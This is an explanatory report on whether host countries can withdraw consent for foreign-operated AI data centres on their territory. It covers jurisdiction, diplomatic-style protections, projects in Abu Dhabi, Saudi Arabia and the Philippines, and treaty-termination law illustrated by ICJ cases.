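# Whether host states can withdraw consent for AI compute on their territory

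## What does it mean to host another country's AI compute, and to withdraw consent?

Many of the computers that train and run advanced AI models are outside their operators' home countries. American companies run data centres across Europe, the Americas and parts of the Middle East, and Chinese companies run them in parts of Africa and South Asia. The host state is the country where the data centre is located, and the home state is the country whose companies own or operate the equipment. Every such arrangement requires the host's consent, which may take the form of a treaty, a contract with a government agency, or only a building permit and a grid connection. Whether the host can withdraw that consent depends a good deal on what it consented to.

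### What the compute does, and why developers put it abroad

AI compute means the specialised chips that do the calculations, together with the buildings, electricity and networks they need. Training creates a model. The model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, and software repeatedly adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. The final numbers, called the model weights, fit in a file, and anyone with a usable copy can run the model without repeating the training. Inference means running the model to answer a question or carry out a task.

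Training and inference both take a lot of hardware. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) cites an estimate that training Grok 4 took 6.4 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025, after building a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia chips. Training used to dominate spending on compute, but inference has been catching up, partly because newer "reasoning" models do more calculation before each answer.

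The two jobs also suit different locations. Inference works better close to users because distance slows responses, while a training run can happen almost anywhere with enough electricity. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, describes the other reasons for building abroad. A large AI site may need gigawatts of power, and a grid connection takes years in some parts of the United States, although the country is still among the fastest in the world at providing one. Permits, environmental reviews and local opposition add further delay. Some American counties already have moratoriums on new data centres, and bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing with bipartisan support. Gulf governments offer cheap energy, quick permits and sovereign wealth to invest.

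Cheap electricity only partly explains which countries attract investment in data centres. Lokshin's World Bank working paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) presents a trade model covering 85 countries, in which hardware accounts for roughly 90 percent of the cost of a unit of compute. Chips cost about the same everywhere, so production costs differ between countries by only 12 to 20 percent. Kyrgyzstan, the cheapest potential producer in the model, has 5 megawatts of capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil, which attract the most such investment among developing economies, are in the middle of the cost ranking. Financing matters more than electricity, since a ten-point gap in the cost of capital adds about $0.29 per chip-hour, around four times the spread in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers.

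If that is roughly right, a large part of what a host sells is its reputation for keeping its word. The model's exact figures deserve some caution because they depend on a price for distrust, which nobody observes directly. But the pattern of actual investment supports the same conclusion.

### The parts of a data centre

An "American data centre in Finland" is usually at least seven separate things, each of which can have a different holder.

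| Layer | Who may hold it | Which state has the most direct hold on it |
|---|---|---|
| Land | A town, a state agency, a private landlord | Host |
| Building | A developer or the operator | Host |
| Power supply | A local grid company and a separate electricity seller | Host |
| Network links | Telecoms carriers | Host, and the countries the cables pass through |
| Chips | The operator, a tenant or a lender | Host physically; the exporting state through licence conditions |
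| Operator | A cloud or data-centre company | Home state; the host too, for local staff and subsidiaries |
| Model weights | An AI developer, often the operator's customer | The developer's home state; the host if it can get a usable copy |

At a planned site in Harjavalta, Finland, the lower layers are split among several parties. According to Castrén & Snellman's *Nscale data centre project*, a notice by the law firm that advised on the deal, the town is selling the land, the energy company Fortum is helping with permits and the design of the grid connection, and Nscale, a European AI infrastructure company, plans the data centre itself. Higher layers are divided again between landlord and tenant. Leases now routinely include a procedure for handling requests from law enforcement, as Mondaq's *Structuring The Next Generation Of Data Centre Tenant Agreements* describes. They include it because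 the police may ask the landlord for data that belong to the tenant.

A 40-megawatt site at Mäntsälä, also in Finland, involved more countries. It was the only data centre that Yandex, the Russian search company, had outside Russia. Yandex was registered in the Netherlands, and a local Finnish company, Nivos, distributed the power, as DatacenterDynamics reported in *Yandex data center in Finland loses power*. So three states had some claim on the business, not counting the countries where its users were.

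*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, using public information. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of the sample's total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share was 56 percent by value. These figures are rough because data collection stopped in 2024 and the researchers could not identify any operator for projects worth 36 percent of the total. The American share of the sample's total investment value could therefore be anywhere from 48 to 84 percent.

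### Two states with a claim on the same machines

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may claim authority, and two matter most here. The first is the territorial principle, under which a state may make and enforce law over what happens within its borders, so a data centre in Finland is under Finnish law whoever owns it. The idea of "compute governance", which Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins examine in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, builds on this principle by holding that a state that hosts the chips can set rules for the AI that runs on them.

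Under the nationality principle, a state may also regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. The US CLOUD Act requires American providers to hand over data in their control wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese firms to assist state intelligence work, including abroad. *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes both laws as following the provider rather than the data.

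Richardson and colleagues caution that claiming jurisdiction does not give a state control. Control depends on whether the state can enforce its claim, whether the company cooperates, and what agreements exist between the governments. A company's home state can often enforce its claim and get the company to cooperate, because the company's headquarters, executives and bank accounts are within its reach.

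In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to cut off two of its most capable models from all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to the order as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, as the newsletter consensusdrift noted in *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, so it switched both models off for every customer. DW reported that the department lifted the restriction about three weeks later. The order applied to users regardless of where the chips were, so a host state's authority over the building that housed them would not have kept the models available to anyone in the country.

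### Why a lease does not move the border

A foreign company that leases or buys land gets property rights under the host's law, but not sovereignty over the land. The host's police, courts and tax office keep their ordinary authority there.

A state can grant another state much broader rights over its territory and still keep sovereignty. The extreme case is the American naval station at Guantánamo Bay. Under the US State Department's *Agreement between the United States and Cuba* (1903), the United States exercises "complete jurisdiction and control" over the area while recognising Cuba's continuing "ultimate sovereignty". A more recent treaty also separates sovereignty from its exercise on Diego Garcia, the Indian Ocean island with a joint British and American base. In the text on file at the Permanent Court of Arbitration (2025), Mauritius is sovereign over the island and, "as sovereign",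 authorises the United Kingdom to exercise Mauritius's rights there. That authorisation would last 99 years from entry into force, according to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026). Britain had not ratified the treaty by late November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mauritius Sets December Deadline for Chagos Archipelago Agreement Deal* (2026).

These documents distinguish between who holds the territory and who runs it from day to day. A host can hand over nearly all of the running while the arrangement still depends on its consent. An ordinary data centre lease hands over very little of it.

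### Inviolability and immunity

A middle option between an ordinary lease and an arrangement like Guantánamo borrows from the law of embassies. Proposals for AI data centres frequently use two terms from that law, which people often treat as synonyms.

Inviolability protects against physical intrusion, while immunity protects against legal process. The *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961), as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, provides for both. Under Article 22, the host's agents may not enter a mission without the consent of its head, and Article 24 protects the mission's archives and documents wherever they are. Article 31 makes a diplomat immune from the host's criminal courts and, with some exceptions, from its civil ones. The host's law still applies to diplomats, and Article 41 requires them to respect it, but the host cannot enforce it against them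 in the usual way. So a server room could be inviolable while the company running it remains open to lawsuits, or the reverse.

Parts of the convention suit computing surprisingly well. The protected "premises" can be part of a building, whoever owns it, so a locked room in somebody else's data centre might qualify. But immunity does not cover a diplomat's commercial activity outside official functions, and a state may not use mission premises in ways incompatible with the work of a mission. Renting chips to paying customers is hard to reconcile with those limits. A company probably cannot protect a commercial cluster by having its government designate the site as mission premises, and a data centre will need its own agreement to get embassy-style protection.

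A host can still end the relationship. The convention rests on mutual consent, and under Article 9 a host can expel any diplomat at any time without giving reasons. The convention governs how the relationship ends. After someone inside the Libyan mission in London shot and killed a policewoman in 1984, Britain broke off relations, and everyone in the mission left the country under the protection of immunity. Denza recounts the case in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* and is firm that even abuse that serious does not entitle the host to enter the mission. After relations are broken off, Article 45 still requires the host to respect and protect the mission's premises, property and archives, even during armed conflict.

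Denza credits much of the convention's success to reciprocity. Every state has diplomats abroad who may suffer if it mistreats the foreign diplomats it hosts. Data centres mostly lack that symmetry, since a small state hosting a huge foreign cluster may have no comparable facility in the other country.

### Four kinds of arrangement

Most foreign compute sits on ordinary commercial sites. The company buys or leases land, gets permits, signs a power contract and is subject to local law, as a factory would be. Nebius, an AI cloud company, is planning a $10 billion site of this kind in Lappeenranta, Finland, for both training and applications. It chose the town partly for its land and grid capacity, according to domain-b's *Nebius expands in Europe with $10 billion AI data centre project*. The host consents to such a site through permits and contracts, and the company has whatever protection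 the host's law and any investment treaty provide.

Sometimes governments add a political agreement, which places the campus under an intergovernmental framework. The best-known example is the five-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi. Such a framework can make it easier to agree on chip exports and security rules, but it need not be binding. Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, has a planned hub in the Philippines, but the declaration behind it is two pages long and has no enforcement mechanism, according to the Lowy Institute's *The Philippines has a golden chance to get Pax Silica right*.

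A special legal zone goes further, because the host agrees to set aside some of its own law inside it. The United States seems to have wanted such a zone for the same Philippine hub, a 4,000-acre site at New Clark City (The Next Web, *The US is building a 4,000-acre AI hub in the Philippines*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the hub would operate under American common law and that American personnel would have diplomatic immunity. The head of the Philippine agency in charge of the land confirmed that the United States had asked for this and said the Philippines had refused. He told reporters that the hub will be a "regular business development contract" under two Philippine statutes (The Global Filipino Magazine, *PH rejects US bid for diplomatic immunity*). A project can therefore involve a good deal of diplomacy and still have the legal status of an ordinary commercial site.

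A data embassy holds a foreign state's data and equipment in the host's territory under the foreign state's law, with protections modelled on those of a diplomatic mission. Estonia and Monaco have data embassies in Luxembourg. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reported that the Abu Dhabi company G42 was offering the idea to other governments, and that Saudi Arabia had drafted a law on data embassies but not yet enacted it. Data embassies were developed for government records, so extending them to a private company's training cluster would be a considerable step.

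### Four ways to withdraw

Withdrawal of consent is any act by which the host ends its permission. A host can also lose a site without withdrawing consent. In March 2026, for example, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East, though no host had ended its permission.

The most orderly way to withdraw consent is termination on notice, in which one party ends the agreement by telling the other in advance, giving it time to leave. Britain and the United States have such a clause in their 1966 agreement on Diego Garcia. Under the interpretation in Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026), one side alone can end the agreement with two years' notice, even though it contemplates an "indefinitely long" use of the islands.

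Non-renewal is quieter, since the host only has to decline an extension when the term runs out. This requires a fixed term, which the Guantánamo lease lacks. The lease runs "for the time required" for a naval station, so Cuba has no date on which it could let it lapse.

A host can also leave the agreement in place but make operation unworkable through power, permits, taxes, visas or network access. A power cut at Yandex's data centre in Mäntsälä, Finland, shows how this could work, though a private company caused it. Ilmatar, which sold the site its electricity, confirmed to The Register (2022) that it had ended a contract due to run until 2026, but would not give a reason. The grid supply stopped on 25 April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Nivos said that the site no longer had an energy contract, and more than a week later the data centre was still running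 on diesel generators, apparently at reduced capacity, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Yandex seeks new electricity contract as Finland data center runs on diesel*. Yandex was not on any sanctions list at the time, and neither outlet reported a government order. On those facts, Finland did not withdraw consent. But a government with influence over its utilities could cut off a site in the same way without formally revoking anything, and the operator would struggle to prove who was responsible.

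Taking control is the most drastic form of withdrawing consent. The host seizes the site, requisitions it, or puts its own managers in charge. Unlike in the other three forms, the host is trying to keep the compute rather than get rid of it. How much it would gain is uncertain, because the chips are worth far less without the software, spare parts and people needed to run them.

### Power, right and cost

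Arguments about whether a host "can" withdraw consent often confuse its power to withdraw, its right to withdraw and the consequences of withdrawing. A host has the power if it can in fact stop the site from operating, and the right if its own law, contracts and treaties allow it to withdraw. The consequences can include compensation payments, lost investment, retaliation and the loss of services that the host's own people were using.

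A host can easily have the power to act without the right to, and vice versa. Police with a locksmith could enter a data embassy, but they would have no right to do so. A court may have the right to order an operator to hand over model weights but no power to get them if staff abroad have already erased the file. Cost can restrain a host that has both power and right, but it can also constrain the other side. Brookings worries that moving a large cluster would be so expensive that the host would gain leverage without having to act. Even the small affair at Mäntsälä had a local cost, because the data centre's waste heat had been warming the town. Once the grid supply stopped, the district heating system had to run on light fuel oil and natural gas.

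## Which AI projects are hosted abroad today, and whose law governs them?

A host's right to end an arrangement depends on what the parties signed. For the largest recent projects, governments and companies have announced power capacity and dollar figures but have mostly kept the leases, security conditions and any exit clauses private. The table covers a campus in Abu Dhabi that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building with American companies, a commercial campus on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, and an industrial hub in the Philippines. The Philippine hub probably won't contain a large data centre, but it has produced the most public argument so far about whose law should apply on such a site.

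| | UAE–US campus, Abu Dhabi | Oxagon, Saudi Arabia | New Clark City, Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Ownership not public | DataVolt will own the campus; title to the land not public | A Philippine state agency |
| Builder | G42 | DataVolt and Humain | The US government as main tenant, or a joint venture |
| Operator | American companies with G42 | DataVolt; Nebius for its own hardware | Undecided |
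| Chips | Ownership not public | Nebius for its share; the rest not public | No large AI cluster planned |
| Training or inference | Regional cloud services; training not excluded | Customers' work; training not excluded | Neither, beyond what factories on the site need |
| Law | No published exception to UAE law | No published exception to Saudi law | Philippine law, according to Philippine officials |
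| Duration and exit | Not public | Not public | Renewal by mutual consent, termination for breach; length unsettled |

### The UAE–US campus in Abu Dhabi

Presidents Donald Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025. The plan was for 5 gigawatts of data centres on 10 square miles, with 1 gigawatt in the first phase, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 is building the campus and will operate it with several American companies. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

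This gives the UAE more ways to withdraw than an ordinary host has. It could use its public powers over permits and electricity, or G42 could have a commercial dispute with its partners, and outsiders might struggle to tell the two apart. The UAE also has more to lose, because G42 is investing in the project as well as building it.

The campus rests on a framework between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Neither government seems to have published the text, but they did publish American and Emirati versions of a press release. In the American version, Sheikh Tahnoun praises "today's agreement". In the Emirati version, the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), he makes the same remark about "today's unveiling of this campus". Only the American version mentions the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion, which means chips, or remote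 access to them, reaching people whom the United States wants to exclude. It is also the only one to quote Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the agreement's "strong security guarantees", though he calls the deal an agreement in the Emirati version too. Perhaps press officers were editing for different audiences. But a lawyer could not tell from either version what the UAE had promised or whether the promise was binding.

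The published American conditions mostly concern who may use the machines. American companies will operate the data centres, and only American hyperscalers (the very large cloud companies) and approved cloud providers may use the compute, though it is unclear who approves those providers. The governments also said they would strengthen know-your-customer checks, in which a cloud company establishes who is really renting its machines. The release omits the number of chips, how G42 and the American companies will divide them, and who will own them.

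According to Reuters, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to Nvidia's chips. It also agreed to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The UAE therefore has assets at stake in the United States, which is more reciprocity than most hosts of data centres can offer.

The site appears to be mainly for inference. The Commerce Department stressed fast service to the nearly half of the world's people who live within 3,200 kilometres of it. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the first phase could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. But the partners have not ruled out training, and the first phase would be big enough for it.

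Neither version of the release mentions American law, immunity or inviolable premises. If the framework contains nothing on those points either, Emirati law applies to the campus as it does to any other site in the country, and American law applies to the American operators because of their nationality. The public does not know how long the arrangement lasts, how much notice either side must give, or who keeps the equipment afterwards.

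Construction of the first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, began in 2025. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported in June that the cluster would start operating before the end of the year. Reuters put the initial capacity at 200 megawatts, which is 4 percent of the planned total.

The remainder may not be built where the two presidents said it would be. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that the UAE had begun revising the plan after Iran attacked Gulf data centres in March 2026. Four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of a single campus. Some facilities might be underground, and those with the most sensitive data might go inside mountains, which are mainly in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

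Dispersal would change the question of consent somewhat, because each site would need its own land, grid connection and permits, possibly from a different emirate. The authorities could put pressure on one site without affecting the others, and the operator could move work from that site to another. The first phase will probably remain a special case. Two people confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and the two governments would struggle to treat a dispute there as purely commercial.

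### Saudi Arabia's commercial campuses

In Saudi Arabia the state's ownership is more open. The Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, owns 51 percent of Humain, the kingdom's main AI company. The oil company Saudi Aramco acquired the other 49 percent on 1 November 2026, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. The state's National Infrastructure Fund has also agreed to provide up to $667 million in financing, a little under half of it for chips and the rest for substations, transmission and grid connections.

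Humain's best-documented foreign customer is Nebius, the Netherlands-based company that is also planning the Lappeenranta site in Finland. In October 2026 Nebius signed a preliminary framework to take up to 50 megawatts at a campus in Oxagon, an industrial city within Neom. Humain is developing the campus with the Saudi firm DataVolt, which will own and operate it, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Nebius would install its own Nvidia-based hardware there, Arab News reported in *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*.

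Only about 100 megawatts of the site are under construction, out of a planned first phase of 360 megawatts and an eventual 1.5 gigawatts. The schedule has also shifted slightly. In August, CNA's *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center* gave 2028 for the first facility, while the plan announced with Nebius has capacity arriving in phases from the end of 2027.

Nebius will have a weaker position at Oxagon, where it would own little besides the chips, than in Finland, where it is developing the site itself. If the power failed at Oxagon or guards turned its engineers away, its first complaint would be against its landlord, and it might take some time to establish whether the landlord was acting for the state.

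An American company may own none of the hardware it uses abroad. Humain has expanded its Nvidia order to as much as 84 megawatts of computing hardware and set aside 50 megawatts of that for one American customer, described as unnamed in The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If Humain keeps ownership of those chips, as the reports suggest, the customer will be renting everything from a company owned by the host state. Withdrawing consent would then look like a supplier cancelling a contract, and the customer would have no building or hardware to defend, only its data, its model weights and its rights under the contract.

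Humain's whole Nvidia order is about 27,000 chips. That is less than a seventh of the number in the cluster xAI built before releasing Grok 4, though each of the newer chips does more work. At the same ratio of chips to power, the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would hold around 320,000 chips. Judging by size alone, Abu Dhabi is the more likely place to train a frontier model, and Humain's current order looks better suited to serving customers.

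None of the parties seems to have published a contract for either deal, and the Nebius framework is only preliminary, so for now either side can probably withdraw without much penalty. Unless Saudi Arabia enacts its draft law on data embassies, the sites remain ordinary commercial ones under Saudi law. Their best protection may be Humain's need for outside finance. The state company wants 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. It intends to sign up customers before building and use their contracts to raise that finance, which gives it a good reason to honour those contracts.

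### New Clark City and the Pax Silica declaration

The Philippine hub is the flagship site of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition. Seven countries signed its declaration in Washington in December 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). The Philippines joined in April 2026. The European Commission signed on behalf of the European Union in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August there were 25 signatories, according to *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank.

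Ceferino Rodolfo, the Philippine trade official who signed for Manila, said that a country can simply end its commitment, according to SunStar's *Pax Silica AI hub to start development in 3-5 years* (2026). He thinks a country that leaves would lose access to the coalition's innovations and its status as a "trusted partner". Any rights over the land at New Clark City have to come from a separate agreement, which the two governments have been arguing about since April.

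The argument began when the United States announced an "economic security zone" at the site in Tarlac province, north of Manila. The Wall Street Journal report about American common law and diplomatic immunity, which Slashdot quoted at length, also said the United States would occupy the land rent-free and administer it under a two-year lease, renewable for 99 years. The newspaper called the plan "largely conceptual", but this got less attention.

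"American common law" could mean only that contracts in the hub would be governed by American law. Companies often choose New York or English law for their contracts, and this takes no authority away from the country where they do business. The phrase could also mean replacing the host's courts and regulators across 4,000 acres, which would take away much of the host's authority there. The State Department's statement, as reported by Beltran in *Can a US-governed 'Pax Silica' hub turn Philippines into a chip powerhouse?*, mentioned American expertise in regulation as well as in contract law and dispute resolution, so it did not settle which was meant.

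On 24 April Philippine officials published the preliminary term sheet that the two sides had signed. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine-US 'economic security zone' eyes groundbreaking before Marcos steps down in 2028* (2026) gives the fullest account. The Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), the state agency that develops former military land, keeps ownership of the site. The United States becomes the "master lessee", a tenant that develops the whole site and builds its roads and utilities. It pays no rent for the first two years, and a later agreement will set the rent after that. Renewal requires the written consent of both sides.

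Joshua Bingcang, who heads the BCDA, said the agency would have to approve the development plan and could impose penalties or terminate the agreement for breach. He also said the final structure might be a joint venture or a concession instead of a plain lease.

On those terms the Philippines could leave fairly easily by declining to renew, without alleging a breach or paying for an early exit. If the first period is the two years the Wall Street Journal described, counted from signing, it would end in April 2028, about two months before President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. leaves office. Terminating for breach mid-term would be harder, partly because the tenant is a foreign government. Suing or evicting a foreign state raises immunity questions that do not come up with a private company, even when the lease contains no special protections.

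The ease of exit helps explain what the Americans asked for. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, visited the site on 18 May and said that investors spending billions needed their investments "to outlive administrations in both of our countries", The Next Web reported. Philippine presidents serve a single six-year term. Helberg suggested negotiating measures such as designating the hub as diplomatic property, according to Manila Bulletin's *US wants American law to govern new Philippine AI hub* (2026).

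Bingcang refused the same day on the basis of two Philippine statutes, the Investors' Lease Act and the BCDA's own charter, according to BusinessWorld's *BCDA rejects US jurisdiction claims on AI hub*. The Global Filipino Magazine reported that the Department of Justice had already approved that legal basis. Helberg said separately that the two governments now had two years to negotiate investor protections. A week later, Manila Bulletin's *PCCI backs rejection of US immunity* (2026) reported an assurance that the Americans would not seek immunity from criminal or civil law. Even so, Washington had not clearly accepted the refusal. The same article noted that Helberg had kept the request open for those two years and had since written on X that the hub would combine the certainty of "American law" with Asian speed.

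The 99-year lease is the least unusual of the terms in the press reports. Since September 2025, Philippine law has let any foreign investor lease private land for up to 99 years in total, subject to conditions, as Baker McKenzie's *Philippines* explains. TNW (2026) was still discussing a 99-year lease as part of the deal in June, after the refusal of immunity. One point about the legal basis is unclear, because the Act covers private land, while Bingcang has described the site as public land with its title in the BCDA's name (Campued, in *BCDA debunks 'myths' concerning Pax Silica project*). The Department of Justice presumably has an answer, but a mistake about the statute could give a later government or a court a reason to call the lease invalid.

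By the summer it had also become doubtful that the hub would host much AI compute. In July Bingcang still listed computing and data infrastructure among its purposes and estimated that the finished site would need around 3 gigawatts. But in August, according to SunStar, he told reporters, "We will not put up data centers here". Any data centres on the site would serve the chip companies located there, and facilities for global customers would have to go elsewhere. The plan is now to process minerals and make components, starting with about 500 hectares within three to five years. New Clark City is an industrial hub with no confirmed role in training AI models. It is relevant to AI compute mainly as a precedent, showing what the United States asked of a friendly host and what that host refused.

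The binding agreement is taking longer than officials expected. In April Bingcang expected a formal lease within six months. At a Senate hearing in August, officials admitted that the foreign investors had not submitted a development plan and that consultations with local communities were incomplete (Newsbytes.PH's *Pax Silica plans still unclear as BCDA admits lack of local consultation* (2026)). By September the target was November (Gulf News' *Apple, Nvidia, TSMC on Philippines wish list* (2026)). On 4 November the presidential palace said that it had only a draft, that it was waiting for the American reply, and that the hub's governance was still under negotiation (the Daily Tribune's *Philippines awaits US response on Pax Silica deal, Palace says* (2026)).

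Trump's visit to Manila later that month ended without a signed agreement. Jose Manuel Romualdez, the Philippine ambassador in Washington, said that some provisions were unresolved and that it was better not to rush (Daily Tribune's *Romualdez* (2026)). But Rodolfo saw no significant substantive obstacle and hoped to have an agreement by the end of the year, according to HeadTopics' *Philippines says Pax Silica deal not to be signed at ASEAN Summit*. The same report said Philippine officials expected to include a clause that explicitly preserves sovereignty and denies diplomatic immunity to foreign staff.

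If both governments sign such a clause, it will probably end the dispute over jurisdiction. Until then, the refusal rests largely on what Philippine officials have told reporters, and Bingcang, the bluntest of them, is leaving the BCDA for another agency (Daily Tribune, *BCDA shakeup won't derail Pax Silica push*, 2026). A successor who wanted to concede would face a good deal of public resistance. The nearby Clark base was an American military staging post, and thousands of people protested against Pax Silica around Trump's visit.

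The palace has invited students to submit a position paper on the deal, while a network of opponents has asked the government to publish the draft. In *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal*, Smith (2026) agrees that the draft should be published, arguing that people cannot comment meaningfully on an agreement they have not been allowed to read.

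## Does international law let a state take back its consent?

Philippine officials relied on two domestic statutes when they refused American jurisdiction at New Clark City. International law has a broader rule that one government may station its people on another's territory only while the other agrees, with a few exceptions such as self-defence. A host can normally withdraw informal permission whenever it likes, but it can lawfully leave a treaty only in the ways that the treaty or the general law of treaties allows, and sometimes it cannot leave unilaterally.

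### Permission without a treaty

The leading case on withdrawing informal permission is *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), decided by the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states. The court had to decide when Ugandan troops lost their permission to be in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. President Laurent-Désiré Kabila had let them operate there after he took power in May 1997, to fight anti-Ugandan rebels near the border. In April 1998 the two governments signed a protocol on border security. Relations then broke down, and on 28 July Kabila announced that he had ended the Rwandan military presence and that this marked "the end of the presence of all foreign military forces in the Congo".

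Uganda argued that Kabila's statement referred only to the Rwandans, and that Congo in any case had to denounce the protocol formally. The Court agreed that the statement was ambiguous but rejected the second argument. Congo had given its permission before the protocol existed, so it could withdraw it at any time, "without further formalities being necessary". The judges held that consent had ended by 8 August 1998 at the latest, because Congo had publicly accused Uganda and Rwanda of invading at a summit that closed that day.

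Uganda had also gone beyond what Congo allowed. Congo had consented only to action against rebels on the eastern border, and the Court said those limits of place and purpose would have applied even if the consent had lasted longer. By the same reasoning, a host that informally let a foreign government install backup servers could argue that it had never agreed to a military training cluster.

The Court also considered whether agreeing to a withdrawal timetable renews consent. A ceasefire agreement in July 1999 gave foreign forces 180 days from signature to withdraw and required them to stay in their recorded positions until then. Uganda argued that this was fresh consent. The Court held that Congo had only accepted an orderly way of ending the situation, without recognising it as lawful. So a host that gives a foreign government six months to leave probably does not renew its consent, though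 it would be wise to say that in writing.

The analogy with data centres is limited, because troops who stay without permission are using force against the host, while a company's servers are private property on land under the host's law. But the case shows that informal permission gives the guest government little protection. The unpublished framework behind the Abu Dhabi campus may be no more than informal permission.

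### What a treaty changes

The rules for leaving a treaty are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (VCLT)*, which is separate from the 1961 convention on diplomats. It applies to written agreements between states that are "governed by international law", whatever they are called. A company's lease therefore cannot be a treaty. A lease between two governments can be one, unless they have placed it under one country's domestic law, as Philippine officials say they intend to do for New Clark City.

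The United States is not a party to the convention. But according to the entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* on Kris Yotam's wiki, it treats parts of the convention as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed. The International Court of Justice has also treated most of the rules on ending treaties as customary law, so an American hosting treaty would be subject to much the same tests as any other state's.

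| Article | When a state may end the treaty | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | As the treaty's own terms allow, or at any time if all parties agree | The state must follow the treaty's own procedure |
| 56 | The treaty has no exit clause, but the parties meant to allow exit or the nature of the treaty implies it | At least 12 months' notice |
| 60 | The other side commits a material breach, by repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose | A minor breach is not enough |
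| 61 | Something indispensable for carrying out the treaty has permanently disappeared | A temporary loss only suspends the treaty; a state cannot rely on a loss that its own breach caused |
| 62 | Circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way the parties did not foresee | The old circumstances were an essential basis of consent, and the change radically transforms what remains to be done |

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a host state cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless it shows that both sides intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state relying on breach, impossibility or changed circumstances must notify the other side, give its reasons and normally wait at least three months for objections.

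Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, Article 70 frees them from performing a treaty once it ends but preserves rights and obligations that arose before then. After a lawful termination, a host could stop guarding the site or supplying it with cheap power, but it would still owe any payment that had already fallen due. The article doesn't specify who keeps the equipment or how long the operator has to remove it, so negotiators who care about the chips need to write those terms themselves.

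### Hungary's attempt to leave a treaty

The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), a dispute over dams on the Danube, is the best guide to how strictly judges apply these rules. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and run a joint system of locks and hydroelectric plants, with the main works at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. After intense criticism at home, Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October. Czechoslovakia, whose section was nearly finished, began building an alternative that would divert the river on its own territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary announced that the treaty would end six days later.

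The treaty had no exit clause. The Court found no sign that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal, since they had set up a "long-standing and durable" system of joint investment and operation. Hungary therefore needed one of the exceptional grounds for ending a treaty, and it invoked nearly all of them.

It first pleaded necessity, meaning a grave emergency. The Court held that necessity can excuse a state from performing a treaty but cannot end the treaty, and that the duty to perform revives when the emergency is over. A host that cut off a foreign data centre during a power crisis might therefore be excused, but it would have to reconnect the site when the crisis ended.

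Hungary's impossibility argument failed partly because the treaty already let the two governments rebalance economic and environmental aims by negotiation, and partly because Hungary itself had failed to build most of its share. The Court recalled that the states drafting the Vienna Convention had considered making serious financial difficulty a ground for termination and refused. A host that could no longer afford the electricity it had promised therefore probably could not rely on Article 61. A drone strike that damaged a data centre might not be enough either, if the operator could rebuild.

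The Court rejected Hungary's argument about changed circumstances, although this argument sounds stronger. Between 1977 and 1992, communist rule had collapsed in both countries, the project had become less profitable, and people had learned much more about environmental damage. The Court found that the treaty was about energy, flood control and shipping, so the old political order was not an essential basis for it. It also found that profits had not fallen far enough to transform the obligations, and that the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen. It said that a plea of changed circumstances should succeed "only in exceptional cases".

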